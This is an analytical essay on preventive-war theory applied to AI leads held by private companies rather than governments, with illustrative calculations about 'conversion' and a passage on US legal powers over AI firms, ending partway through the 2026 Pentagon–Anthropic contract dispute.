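# Preventive war and the AI lead when companies, not governments, hold it

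## What is a window for war, and why does the theory assume that governments hold the power?

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to become weaker relative to a rival. In the oldest famous example, Thucydides traced the war between Sparta and Athens in the fifth century BCE to the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Scholars of international relations call the period in which a state is tempted to start such a war a "window", a word that came into strategic use in the 1970s. In *Causes of War* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera turned the idea into a testable hypothesis that war is more likely when the relative power of states fluctuates sharply.

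A window of opportunity is a period in which a state has a military advantage that it expects to lose. A window of vulnerability is a period in which a state is exposed to a stronger rival, or expects to be. One state can face both at once, as Japan did in 1941. A secret naval building programme had given Japan temporary superiority in the Pacific, but a far larger American programme would end it between 1942 and 1944. Then the United States stopped selling Japan oil, and its stocks would last two years at most. Admiral Nagano, the naval chief of staff, told his colleagues that September that Japan had a chance of winning then but would only get weaker. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor three months later.

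A power shift, meaning a change over time in what each side could win by fighting, gives the declining state a reason to fight early and the rising state an equally good reason to put war off. Much of the theory is about why the two so often fail to avoid war through a deal in which the rising state concedes whatever it takes to be left alone for a few years.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

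People often use "preventive" and "preemptive" interchangeably. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whether or not the rival plans to attack, while a preemptive attack responds to the belief that the enemy is about to strike. In *Preventive War* (2011), Jack Levy distinguishes the two by motive. A leader who preempts does not want a war, but thinks it is unavoidable and wants the advantage of striking first, whereas a leader who attacks preventively wants a war soon to avoid risking a worse one later.

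Israel's history has examples of each. In June 1967, as Arab armies gathered on its borders, Israel destroyed 254 of Egypt's 385 combat aircraft in one day and lost 19 of its own. Its leaders later testified that they had acted to forestall an Egyptian strike. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor. No Iraqi attack was imminent, but an Iraq with nuclear weapons would have been a much more dangerous neighbour. Real cases usually mix the two motives, and the 1967 attack was partly preventive too, because Israeli officers estimated that each day of waiting would add two hundred Israeli casualties if war came.

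Van Evera distinguishes preemptive from preventive war by asking who gains from haste. When striking first brings an advantage, both sides want to strike first, and each has to fear the other. When power is shifting, only the declining state wants an early war. Better warning of attack lowers the danger of preemption by making surprise harder, but it does little for a state that fears how strong its rival will be in five years.

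Levy uses the word "preventive" only for military force, from a single strike on one facility to a full war. A state that sees its relative power declining can also build up its arms, look for allies, revive its economy or turn to covert action. These policies have the same aim and most carry less risk, so a government considering a preventive attack has several alternatives.

### Why the two sides cannot settle

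War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there must be some way to divide it that would leave both better off than fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to find such a division, and he described three possible reasons: states may hide or misstate their strength, the thing in dispute may be hard to divide, or the parties may be unable to bind themselves to keep a bargain. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that the difficulty of dividing the prize is also a commitment problem, and that one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power, underlies several kinds of war.

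In the preventive form of the commitment problem, a rising state cannot bind itself today not to use its greater strength tomorrow. An invented example shows how this can lead to a war that neither state wants. Suppose two states divide a prize worth 100 this year and another worth 100 next year. The winner of a war this year would take both prizes, but the war would destroy a fifth of each. The declining state would have a 90% chance of winning, so fighting now is worth 144 to it (90% of 160) and 16 to its rival. Both would prefer a peaceful split of 80 to 20 each year, which would give the declining state 160 and its rival 40.

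But next year the odds reverse. The rising state will then win nine times in ten, and a war over the second prize will be worth 72 to it, so it will not settle for 20. The declining state can hope to keep at most 28 next year. Even if its rival gave up all of this year's prize in compensation, the declining state would get 128 in total, less than the 144 it can expect from attacking now, so it attacks. If its chance of winning next year fell only to six in ten, it could count on at least 48 in the second year, and a large enough share of this year's prize would keep the peace. Whether the states fight therefore depends on how much the odds shift between one round of bargaining and the next, and a slow decline lets the rising state spread its compensation over several rounds.

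The rising state may be sincere, so greed alone doesn't explain the problem. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, describes a rising state that would like to give a guarantee and a declining state that would like to accept one, even though both know that the guarantee would be worthless once the balance of power had changed.

Powell also concluded that when the obstacle to a deal is commitment, better knowledge of a rival's capabilities and intentions need not bring peace, and may remove the last reason for waiting. Most earlier formal work on war had assumed that states fight because each side misjudges the other's strength or resolve and asks for too much, and that fighting reveals the truth. In those models, two fully informed states would always find a deal. Powell thought this gave an odd reading of some cases, especially the 1930s.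 Britain's uncertainty about Hitler did shape its early concessions, but it moved towards war as it grew *more* certain of what he wanted, because it concluded that no concession it could bear to make would satisfy him.

Diplomats have faced the same problem. Van Evera points out that Arab leaders in the 1930s doubted any accord with the Zionists partly because they expected the Jewish population of Palestine to grow and the accord to lapse once it had. General Tojo, soon to be Japan's prime minister, feared in September 1941 that the United States would use an agreement to gain strength and then attack. An agreement can work if it freezes the balance of power, but the balance usually shifts because of economic growth or an arms programme, which negotiators seldom control.

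### Germany and the year 1917

Germany's decisions in July 1914 are the standard example. Russia had begun greatly expanding its army and modernizing the railways that would carry it to the front, and expected to finish both by 1917. On Levy's account, German military leaders were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but doubted that they could beat Russia and its ally France together after 1917.

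The chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, said during the crisis that "we shall never hit it again so well as we do now", because the French and Russian expansions were incomplete. The civilian chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, was more hesitant. Van Evera reads him as thinking the window was too small to justify choosing a war against Russia and France, but large enough to justify risking one to crush Serbia, since war, if it had to come, was better then than in a year or two. Early in 1918 Bethmann-Hollweg conceded that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war".

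The case also shows that fear of a preventive attack can lead the rising side to preempt it. A Russian general, Nicholas Janushkevich, later explained that Russia had mobilized early because its leaders knew that Germany was longing for war before the Russian programme was complete. Germany also had a shorter window of only a few weeks within the three-year one, because it could mobilize about a month faster than Russia and would lose that advantage if it let the talks continue. On 30 July Moltke argued for ending the talks for this reason.

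Van Evera judges in retrospect that the German window was unreal, in the sense that Germany could not profit from the war it invited. The window was still just as dangerous, because leaders act on the balance of power they perceive. A government that wrongly believes its time is running out will behave much as it would if the belief were true.

### Do states use their windows?

Scholars disagree about whether windows cause many wars. The historian A. J. P. Taylor held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Richard Ned Lebow was sceptical in his 1984 article *Windows of opportunity: Do states jump through them?* Other sceptics have suggested that rising states start more wars than declining ones.

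States have often passed up windows for war. Britain did not fight the United States as the Americans overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century. The United States let the Soviet Union and then China acquire nuclear weapons. Britain and France did not respond with force in 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland and German rearmament was still at an early stage. Levy cites work by Scott Silverstone, who argues that the two countries feared a preventive war would leave an unstable order that nobody thought legitimate.

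Van Evera examined three cases in detail: Japan in 1940 and 1941, Germany from 1933 to 1945, and the United States from 1950 to 1954. In each, he found that leaders grew more belligerent as their advantage peaked and explained their decisions in terms of windows. Hitler avoided belligerent language while Germany was weak. He then attacked states to the west, which were not the main targets in his ideology, in an order that depended on the opportunities that arose. The political scientist Dale Copeland likewise argues that Japan attacked the United States because its leaders expected economic and military decline, and his general theory of major war centers on the fear of decline.

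The American case went differently. Military spending rose from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954, and as the advantage grew, American policy hardened from Berlin to Indochina. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations required starting a war at the most favourable moment. He did not start one, and Van Evera concedes that the theory failed this part of the test. He explains the failure by arguing that American superiority was going to fade into equality rather than weakness, that a war looked very costly, and that allies would have disapproved.

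This evidence has a gap that bears on Lebow's question. Van Evera did not test whether war is more common when windows are larger, because collecting the data would have taken a massive effort. He tested whether leaders facing windows think and act as the theory predicts. In two of his three cases, he already knew that a very large window had ended in a very large war. Such cases can show how a window leads to war, but not how often a window passes without war. Levy's position seems the safest. He can think of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself, and he prefers to ask under what conditions the motive grows strong.

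Levy argues that the motive for preventive war is stronger if the expected shift in power is large, fast and permanent, and if the declining state believes the rival will exploit its new position. It is weaker if the state has allies available or can recover by its own efforts. For a limited strike on a particular facility, he adds the chance that the strike would work, the likely retaliation, and the time the rival would need to rebuild. A strike that delays the rival by two years may not be worth the risk. Public opinion also matters, because a leader who fights now is blamed for the war, while a successor faces the consequences of waiting.

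Windows seem to be much rarer than people believe. In lecture notes for his course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera calls them "common in perception, rare in reality". He likes to quote Bismarck's remark that preventive war is suicide for fear of death, and he thinks most preventive wars were disasters for the states that began them.

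### Whose power is shifting?

In nearly all of these cases, a government held the power. The theorists assumed this without arguing for it, because their cases gave them no reason to question it. Levy lists sudden shifts that tempted a rival to attack: the completion of Russia's Trans-Siberian railway, which alarmed Japan before 1904, the Russian army reforms due in 1917, the sale of Czechoslovak arms to Egypt in 1955, and Iraq's nuclear programme. A government ordered each of these and could have cancelled it. Israeli planners could take for granted that Saddam Hussein would be free to use whatever the Iraqi reactor produced.

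In the formal models, too, the government holds the power. In Powell's basic model, a state has a probability of winning, *p*, and can use whatever raises *p* as soon as fighting starts. Powell does consider factions within a country, which fight because they cannot commit to a division of its wealth, but his model has no private owner who holds part of *p* and might refuse to hand it over. Levy objects that models of this kind treat power as a single quantity, without distinguishing between armies, economies and technical breakthroughs, but his objection does not cover who owns them.

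Private industry enters the theory indirectly. Van Evera notes that Britain and France together had 17 percent of the world's manufacturing output in 1929 against Germany's 11.1 percent, and infers that they would overtake Germany in arms once they had fully mobilized their economies. Japan's leaders feared American shipyards in the same way. Companies owned many of those factories and yards, but everyone assumed that a government at war could tax the owners, order the ships and crew them with its own sailors. Rivals could also watch the ships being built.

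Advanced AI fits this picture badly. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), in the United States companies seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI, meaning systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. American frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general models of their time, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. The Chinese developers best known abroad, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, are also companies. No government built these models. The US Defense Department's AI office made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025 as a customer, and it does not own their models the way a ministry owns its arsenal.

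An AI lead is also harder to measure than a lead in battleships. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI cannot be counted as easily as planes and missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate, so governments are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models compare companies' products on tests, so they are weak evidence of what either country's armed forces could do with the models. Patell and Guest see some chance that the United States would reach powerful AI well before anyone else, because it has several advantages and a small lead might compound into a large one. Rendall and his co-authors do not think China yet appears determined to race to superintelligence. Some writers expect the winner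 of such a race to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Patell and Guest doubt that this is possible, and Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the probability of a preventive war over AI low in absolute terms. A government that did fear such an advantage would have to estimate how fast a foreign company's models were improving and whether that company's government could use them.

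## How does the reasoning change when a company holds the capability?

When a foreign company pulls ahead in AI, other governments worry mainly about what the company's own government might do with the model. Conversion is the process that turns a company's capability into one its government can use against other states. It takes five steps: the government learns what the company has, gains access to it, adapts it to military or intelligence use, fields it, and decides to use it. A government whose companies lead in AI has to take all five steps, while one that orders its own arms programme skips the first two.

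Suppose that an American company trains a model that finds weaknesses in foreign military software faster than any human team. The company's engineers may need weeks of testing to discover this, and officials will learn of it only if the company tells them or government testers try the model. Officials then need access, which they can buy, as the Defense Department did with its 2025 awards, which had a ceiling of $200 million according to Patell and Guest. But the government usually gets a service on agreed terms. The company keeps the weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and can object to some uses or hold back its newest system.

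An intelligence agency with access then has to run the model on protected computers, combine it with what the agency knows about particular targets, and check that it works on real enemy systems as well as on tests. To field the tool, the agency needs enough computing power and trained operators to make a difference in a war. The president then has to decide to use it against a country that can hit back.

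A step that takes too long has the same effect as a failed step, because the rival's companies may catch up in the meantime. Suppose each step has a 90% chance of succeeding in time if the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance of completing all five is then 59%. At 80% per step, it is 33%. So two foreign analysts who disagree slightly about each step can disagree greatly about the threat. The chances also rise when a government expects a war, because it will press harder at every step. A conversion that looked unlikely in a quiet year could become likely within weeks of a crisis.

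How quickly an AI lead becomes military power depends on the use. Karl Mueller, writing in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, assumes that major economies and militaries will need more than a few years to integrate artificial general intelligence (AGI) widely. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, though Mueller also requires that it can improve itself. In the same collection, James Fearon attributes the lag to engineering, production, and the time people need to adapt and practise. He suspects that the country that gains most militarily will be the one that uses AGI to make its defence industry far more efficient, which he thinks depends more on the abilities of a society and its government than on the AI. That would be slow, whereas breaking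 into enemy networks could be quick, since the model and the weapon are both software. Fearon allows that a one-sided ability to disable an enemy's command systems could greatly strengthen conventional operations for a while, but he does not know whether this is realistic.

The time needed to turn a company's AI lead into a military advantage also matters to the leading country's own government. A window of opportunity requires a military advantage, which a company's lead does not yet provide. If the lead lasts one year and conversion takes three, the lead ends before the government gains that advantage. Burdette and Demelash judge that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A government that wanted to fight with its companies' AI would have to convert the lead first. But it could use ordinary missiles to stop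 a rival from catching up, and so protect a lead that it expected to convert later.

Private ownership may matter less than this suggests. Patell and Guest give three reasons: the government can procure strategic capabilities from companies that remain independent, it may develop closer ties with them later, and foreign governments may believe in close ties that do not exist. They also note that defence contractors already make many American weapons. But a contractor builds a missile to the government's order and specification, and has few other customers for it. The leading AI companies build mostly for a commercial market, so their government buys a finished product as one customer among many.

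### National power and state power

Long before AI, scholars distinguished what a country has from what its government can use. In *From Wealth to Power*, Zakaria (1999) asked why the United States, by 1885 the richest country in the world, was still a minor power by every military, political and diplomatic measure. He described it as a strong nation with a weak state. National power is everything a country's people and economy could supply, and state power is the part the central government can extract and direct. Between 1865 and 1908, American presidents considered extending their influence in places as far apart as Canada, the Dominican Republic and Iceland, but often had to give up because the central government could not draw on the country's wealth. According to a review published by FEE, an American free-market foundation, state and local governments collected much more revenue than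 the federal government in the earlier part of this period.

Zakaria concluded that leaders seek wider influence abroad "when they perceive a relative increase in state power, not national power" (quoted in The National Interest's *Strong State, Weaker Theory*). On this view, a breakthrough at an American or Chinese company adds to national power at once, but adds to state power only if the government converts it to its own use.

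Zakaria's history should not reassure a rival too much, though. The American government was still far behind the European ones when it began to expand its influence. Zakaria argues that a modest improvement in its capacity was enough, once the president had taken charge of foreign policy from Congress. If he is right, a new law or a determined president may be enough to make a large national lead usable. A reviewer in Times Higher Education's *A theory of growing concerns* doubted that the state's capacity explains the pattern at all, because Americans had also lost interest in empire. Of the five steps, this objection concerns the decision to use a capability, which can fail even if every earlier step has succeeded.

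Other scholars tried to measure how much a government can get out of its country. In *The War Ledger* (1980), A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler compared the taxes a government collected with those expected from a country with its kind of economy. They multiplied output by this ratio to estimate power, and used the result to explain how a poor state such as North Vietnam could outlast richer enemies. *State building for future wars* (Taliaferro 2006) defines state power as the relative ability to extract and mobilize resources from society. It argues that this ability shapes how a country responds to outside threats, such as whether it copies the practices of the strongest states.

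Extracting a model is different from taxing a steel company, however, because a government that obtains the model's weights gets a complete copy while the company keeps the original. The copying might take an afternoon. But the government would not get the people who know how to run the model and train its successor, and its copy could be out of date within a year or so. A state that is excellent at collecting taxes could therefore still be bad at this kind of extraction.

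In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, change the balance of power less when they are invented than when they spread through a whole economy, which takes decades and many ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in advanced chemistry, but the United States gained more from the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts. On his account, the country that uses AI most widely would gain the most, wherever the best model came from.

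This lengthens the conversion, because an army that buys the best model has only begun to benefit from it, and it gives the lagging country a way to recover without fighting. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting China to be better at putting the technology to work. In that case, they would want to spy on American companies rather than bomb them. He adds that they might doubt Washington's ability to control and wield an AGI that a private laboratory had built. But Ding's evidence, including the history of machine tools, concerns growth over decades. It is much less relevant to a tool that a few hundred specialists could use against a rival's networks, so it would do little to reassure a government worried about such a tool.

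Conversion is also a matter of degree. According to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a country with a nuclear programme but no assembled weapons can still gain some political influence from it, because rivals have to consider that it might build a bomb if pressed, or might already have one. Scholars disagree about how much influence this gives. Similarly, rivals might treat a government more carefully because of the AI capability its companies could supply in an emergency, even if officials had never asked them for anything.

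### Models in which companies follow their governments

Formal models of the race to AGI mostly leave out how a government turns a company's capability into national power. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace of development and a faster one with less effort to limit risks. One country will reach AGI first and receive the larger payoff. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost that represents the danger of a catastrophe. The report assumes that each country sets its priorities and its companies follow.

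As an invented example, suppose the first country to reach AGI gains 100 and the other gains 40. If neither accelerates, each has an even chance of being first and gains 70 on average. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance to 75%, which adds 15 to its average gain (a quarter of the gap between 100 and 40). If the shared cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both accelerate and average 60 each, when they could have averaged 70 by holding back.

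Now suppose each government expects to be able to use only half of the winner's extra 60, because a company will hold the technology. Accelerating alone is then worth 7.5, less than the shared cost, so a government that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to accelerate. Both may still accelerate, since neither will hold back if the other accelerates, but they can now both hold back if each trusts the other to do the same.

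But companies have their own reasons to hurry. In a repeated version of the game, Abraham and colleagues let countries earn something from ordinary progress in each round before AGI arrives. Restraint is then easier to sustain if a cautious pace earns more in those rounds than a fast one. For a company that sells each new model to paying customers, the fast pace probably earns more. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks commercial rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. So when companies hold the capability, a government may care less about winning the race and have less control over its speed.

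Like the RAND report, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) treats the United States and China as the two players, so it doesn't model a separate step in which a government gets hold of what a company has built. In its simplest game, both countries would gain most from cooperating, but each does best by sabotaging the other. Adding destabilizing new weapons or preemptive strikes makes the outcome worse.

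### Attack now, or wait and see?

A small calculation can put conversion back in. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and it takes the position of a lagging government that is considering an attack because a foreign company has pulled ahead. Everything that the lagging state values counts as 1. Four quantities matter:

- *L* is the loss it would suffer if the leading government gained full use of the company's capability.
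- *q* is the chance that the leading government does so in time.
- *c* is the cost of attacking now.
- *d* is the cost of attacking later, once conversion shows.

Assume that an attack averts the whole loss and that no deal is on offer.

If the lagging government will have no later chance to attack, it compares the certain loss *c* from attacking now with the expected loss *qL* from waiting, and attacks only if *qL* is greater than *c*. With *L* = 0.30 and *c* = 0.15, *q* must exceed 0.5. If *q* is 0.6, roughly what a 90% chance at each of the five steps would give, the expected loss from waiting is 0.18. The lagging government therefore attacks, even though there is a 40% chance that the leading government would never have been able to use the capability.

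A later chance to attack can change this. If the lagging government waits and then sees conversion happening, it can attack and bear the loss *d*, or hold back and bear the loss *L*. It will choose the smaller loss, so its expected loss from waiting is *q* times that amount.

| Situation, with *q* = 0.6 and *L* = 0.30 | Cost of waiting | Cost of attacking now | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later chance to attack | 0.18 | 0.15 | Attack now |
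| Later attack possible at *d* = 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 | Wait |
| Later attack possible at *d* = 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.15 | Attack now |

With *d* = 0.20, the lagging government waits, even though attacking later would be worse for it than attacking now, because it may never have to attack. With *d* = 0.35, attacking later would be worse for it than the loss itself, so the option to attack later is worthless and the government makes the same decision it would make without that option.

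The chance to attack later matters most when the lagging government is moderately unsure about conversion. At these costs, it waits in any case if it thinks conversion less likely than not (*q* below 0.5), and it attacks now if *q* is above 0.75, even if it could attack later. Between those values, it waits only if it can count on attacking later at a cost of 0.20, which means it must be able to see conversion happening and still stop it.

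Suppose also that the lagging government has only some chance of seeing a conversion in time, and that it suffers the full loss if conversion happens and it doesn't see it in time. With *q* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.20, that chance must be above one half for waiting to have a lower expected loss than attacking now. At one in four, the expected loss from waiting is 0.165, and the lagging government attacks.

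The two assumptions favour attack. A strike on a data centre might only delay a company. If an attack averted half of the loss, a lagging government with no later chance to attack would barely break even at *c* = 0.15, even if it were certain of conversion. Bargaining may also be easier than the calculation allows, because a slow conversion leaves more time for concessions.

### When conversion is hard to see

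In practice, a lagging government would seldom know whether conversion had begun. Debs and Monteiro (2014) study this kind of uncertainty in *Known Unknowns*. Earlier theorists held that economic growth can shift power far and fast enough to cause a preventive war, but Debs and Monteiro point out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investment, which a government chooses. If rivals can see that choice perfectly, the model predicts peace, because the government knows that arming would bring a preventive attack and so does not arm. If it might arm undetected, it may be tempted to present its rivals with a fait accompli, and rivals who know this may attack without conclusive evidence.

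Their case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. American leaders could not rule out that Saddam Hussein was secretly rebuilding his weapons programmes, and they attacked. American inspectors later found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme. In terms of the calculation, the Americans had a high estimate of *q*, which was wrong, and little confidence that they would see the danger in time.

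An AI lead held by companies combines both kinds of shift. The companies' progress resembles economic growth, because no government ordered it and none could easily cancel it, while conversion resembles military investment, because officials choose it. A lagging government might then tolerate the foreign company and threaten to attack only if its own government starts to convert the company's models. If everyone could see conversion, the threat alone might prevent it, and nobody would incur *c* or *d*. This seems the best argument that private ownership makes preventive war less likely, but conversion could be easy to hide. Iraq's reactor stood in the open near Baghdad, whereas officials could copy a model into a classified data centre without any change visible to satellites.

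*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme with imperfect information. Without a deal, the state waits until the rival seems about to succeed and then attacks, much as the lagging government does in the second row of the table. It may learn of the programme's progress too late to stop the weapon, or attack a programme that was not close to success. Bas and Coe conclude that historical evidence fits this pattern, and that better monitoring can sometimes encourage proliferation. This is probably because a state that trusts its intelligence can let the programme continue for longer.

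Nuclear programmes have recognizable milestones, such as a stock of enriched uranium or a test explosion. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Without one, a cautious government may wait indefinitely, while a frightened one may treat an ordinary contract as a reason to attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that shared knowledge of what each side's AI can do probably makes war less likely, but could also alarm a government that had underestimated its rival.

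Companies' independence from the state partly determines how clearly outsiders can see conversion. In the Oxford thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) argues that a state can more easily press companies to divert a civilian technology to military use when they are more subordinate to it. Foreign governments then find it harder to tell the two uses apart. Subordination therefore favours an early attack, both by raising *q* and by making conversion harder to see. Independence has the opposite effects, but only if foreign governments believe in it. Kot bases the argument on a single case, American export controls against China, and acknowledges that this limits how far it applies elsewhere.

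### What private ownership does to each quantity

Private ownership probably lowers *q* because the company could delay or refuse at the first two steps. How much it lowers *q* depends on what Washington and Beijing can make their companies do. If each step succeeds 80% of the time instead of 90%, *q* falls from about 0.6 to 0.33, and the lagging government waits even if it will have no later chance to attack. But a foreign government that regards the company as an arm of the state will use the higher value of *q*, whatever the company's contracts allow.

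Ownership may also reduce *L*, the loss if conversion succeeds. A company that wants customers will sell abroad or publish some of its methods, so the rest of the world gains part of what it invents. But a company can also hurt a lagging country without any conversion, by taking over its markets, and the calculation omits that loss. Learning that the foreign army has no access to the company's AI would do little to reassure a lagging government that fears mainly for its economy. If Fearon is right, *L* is lower for countries with nuclear weapons, whoever owns the AI. He doubts that AGI would let any state destroy a well-protected nuclear force in a first strike, so even a converted lead would give limited power to coerce such a country.

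The cost of attacking now, *c*, is harder to judge. Companies may be easier to attack than armies, because they have civilian buildings, commercial networks and employees who travel. Mueller notes that some ways of attacking AI would need very little investment, and that an attacker may expect to escape blame for sabotage or a cyberattack. If *c* fell from 0.15 to 0.10 and nothing else changed, the lagging government in the second row of the table would attack instead of waiting. But the methods that need little investment probably achieve less. Sabotage that delays a company by three months doesn't avert the loss, so the calculation shouldn't use the same value of *L* for it. An openly violent attack on a company would also be an attack on the country where it is located, and allies might condemn it more quickly than a strike on a weapons plant, which would raise *c*.

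The cost of attacking later, *d*, depends on what the government does during conversion. Once officials value a model as a weapon, they are likely to guard the company's buildings, move copies to military sites and threaten retaliation, perhaps with the converted capability itself, all of which raises *d*. But an attacker with proof of conversion could more easily justify the attack to other countries, which lowers *d*. A government takeover of the company would be the clearest proof, and also the kind most likely to come with soldiers guarding the site.

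If companies are easy to attack both before and after conversion, *c* and *d* are both lower and the decision need not change. At *c* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.13, with *q* still at 0.6, the expected loss from waiting is about 0.08, so waiting is still better than attacking now. The danger comes when *c* is much smaller than *d*, as it is for a company that is easy to attack today but will be under military guard next year. As long as *d* is smaller than *L*, the lagging government attacks now if *q* is greater than *c*/*d*. At *c* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.25, it would attack if the chance of conversion were above one in five.

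## Could Washington use a lead held by American companies?

In one sentence of his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that China's leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and wield an AGI built by an American laboratory. He doesn't argue for this, but he describes China's AI industry as more centrally controlled, so he probably has private ownership in mind. To control a model, the government has to get it from the company on terms that suit the armed forces, and to wield it, the armed forces have to make it useful before rivals catch up. Mueller wrote in September 2025, and since then the American government has tested both abilities with one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

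### Buying access

Washington normally gets a company's model by paying for it. The Pentagon's 2025 awards had a ceiling of $200 million each, but it initially committed only about $2 million to OpenAI. Sums like these give a buyer little leverage. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is more than the Pentagon could have paid Anthropic under its award.

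The armed forces still got access quickly. Anthropic announced in November 2024 that it would supply Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through the contractor Palantir. By February 2026, according to Amodei, they were using it on classified networks for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul, in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, relays an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. According to a CNBC report relayed by the website Freedom Bunker in *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), they were also using it in the war with Iran.

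Both accounts are second-hand. If they are right, a commercial model went through all five steps of conversion in about fourteen months, with a willing company. It is unclear what difference Claude made. American forces outmatched both Venezuela and Iran even without AI, so a Chinese planner could learn little from either campaign about what the models would add against China.

### What the Defense Production Act compels

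If a company refuses to sell, a president can use the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War. The act lets the government require a company to accept an order that serves national defence and to fill it before other customers' orders. The government can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which might include the data centres where companies train their models. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 priority orders a year, mostly for ordinary military goods. The act also lets officials demand information from industry. President Biden used this power in a 2023 executive order to make companies report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

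The act's reach into an AI company depends on what the government orders. It would easily cover an order to run Claude for the army ahead of commercial customers on Anthropic's usual terms. It is less clear that it covers an order for the same service without the company's restrictions on use. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for an item the supplier doesn't supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic could argue that its restrictions are established terms, and that Claude without them is a product it has never sold. The government could reply that the act lets a president set the conditions on which he allocates a service.

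Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell the weights of their best models, so they could argue that the Defense Production Act doesn't cover something they make only for themselves. The government could reply that the act defines materials to include technical information that goes with a product. An order to retrain a model to carry out tasks it now refuses would be the hardest to justify, because it would compel engineers to make something new and the company could claim that its training choices are protected speech. No court has settled these questions for an AI model.

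Even a clear legal duty may not make a company do good work. A person who wilfully disobeys the Defense Production Act faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and a judge can order compliance. But a judge would struggle to tell whether a company's engineers had done their best. When the Trump administration used the act in 2020 to make General Motors build ventilators, it could check compliance by counting the machines. A model that engineers had retrained half-heartedly might pass every test and still fail in the field.

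### Taking over a company

The Supreme Court has limited a president's power to take control of private industry in an emergency. On 8 April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons. The companies sued. On 2 June the Court ruled six to three, in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him that power.

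In a concurring opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his actions and lowest when he acts against its will. If Congress has been silent, he acts in a "zone of twilight". In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes, so Truman's power was at the weak end of this scale.

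A president who wanted a company's weights would be in a similar position unless a statute authorized him to take them. The original Defense Production Act let the president requisition property, but Truman's lawyers thought the process too cumbersome for the steel crisis, and Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The selective service law still lets a president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, though Congress wrote it with factories in mind. In an emergency, Congress could also pass a new law within days.

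Seizure has worked before, even outside a war. In June 1941, six months before Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt sent troops to reopen a strikebound aircraft factory in California, and production soon resumed. But the factory's managers were willing to cooperate, and the strikers went back to jobs they already knew. Troops could secure an AI company's model weights, but they could not make its researchers train the next model.

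Courts also do not always act in time to stop a president. Truman kept formal control of the steel mills for almost eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled against him. A government that needed a model for one short operation might finish using it before a judge's order took effect.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026

The dispute began over a contract term. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes a later court opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the secretary of defence, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept the term.

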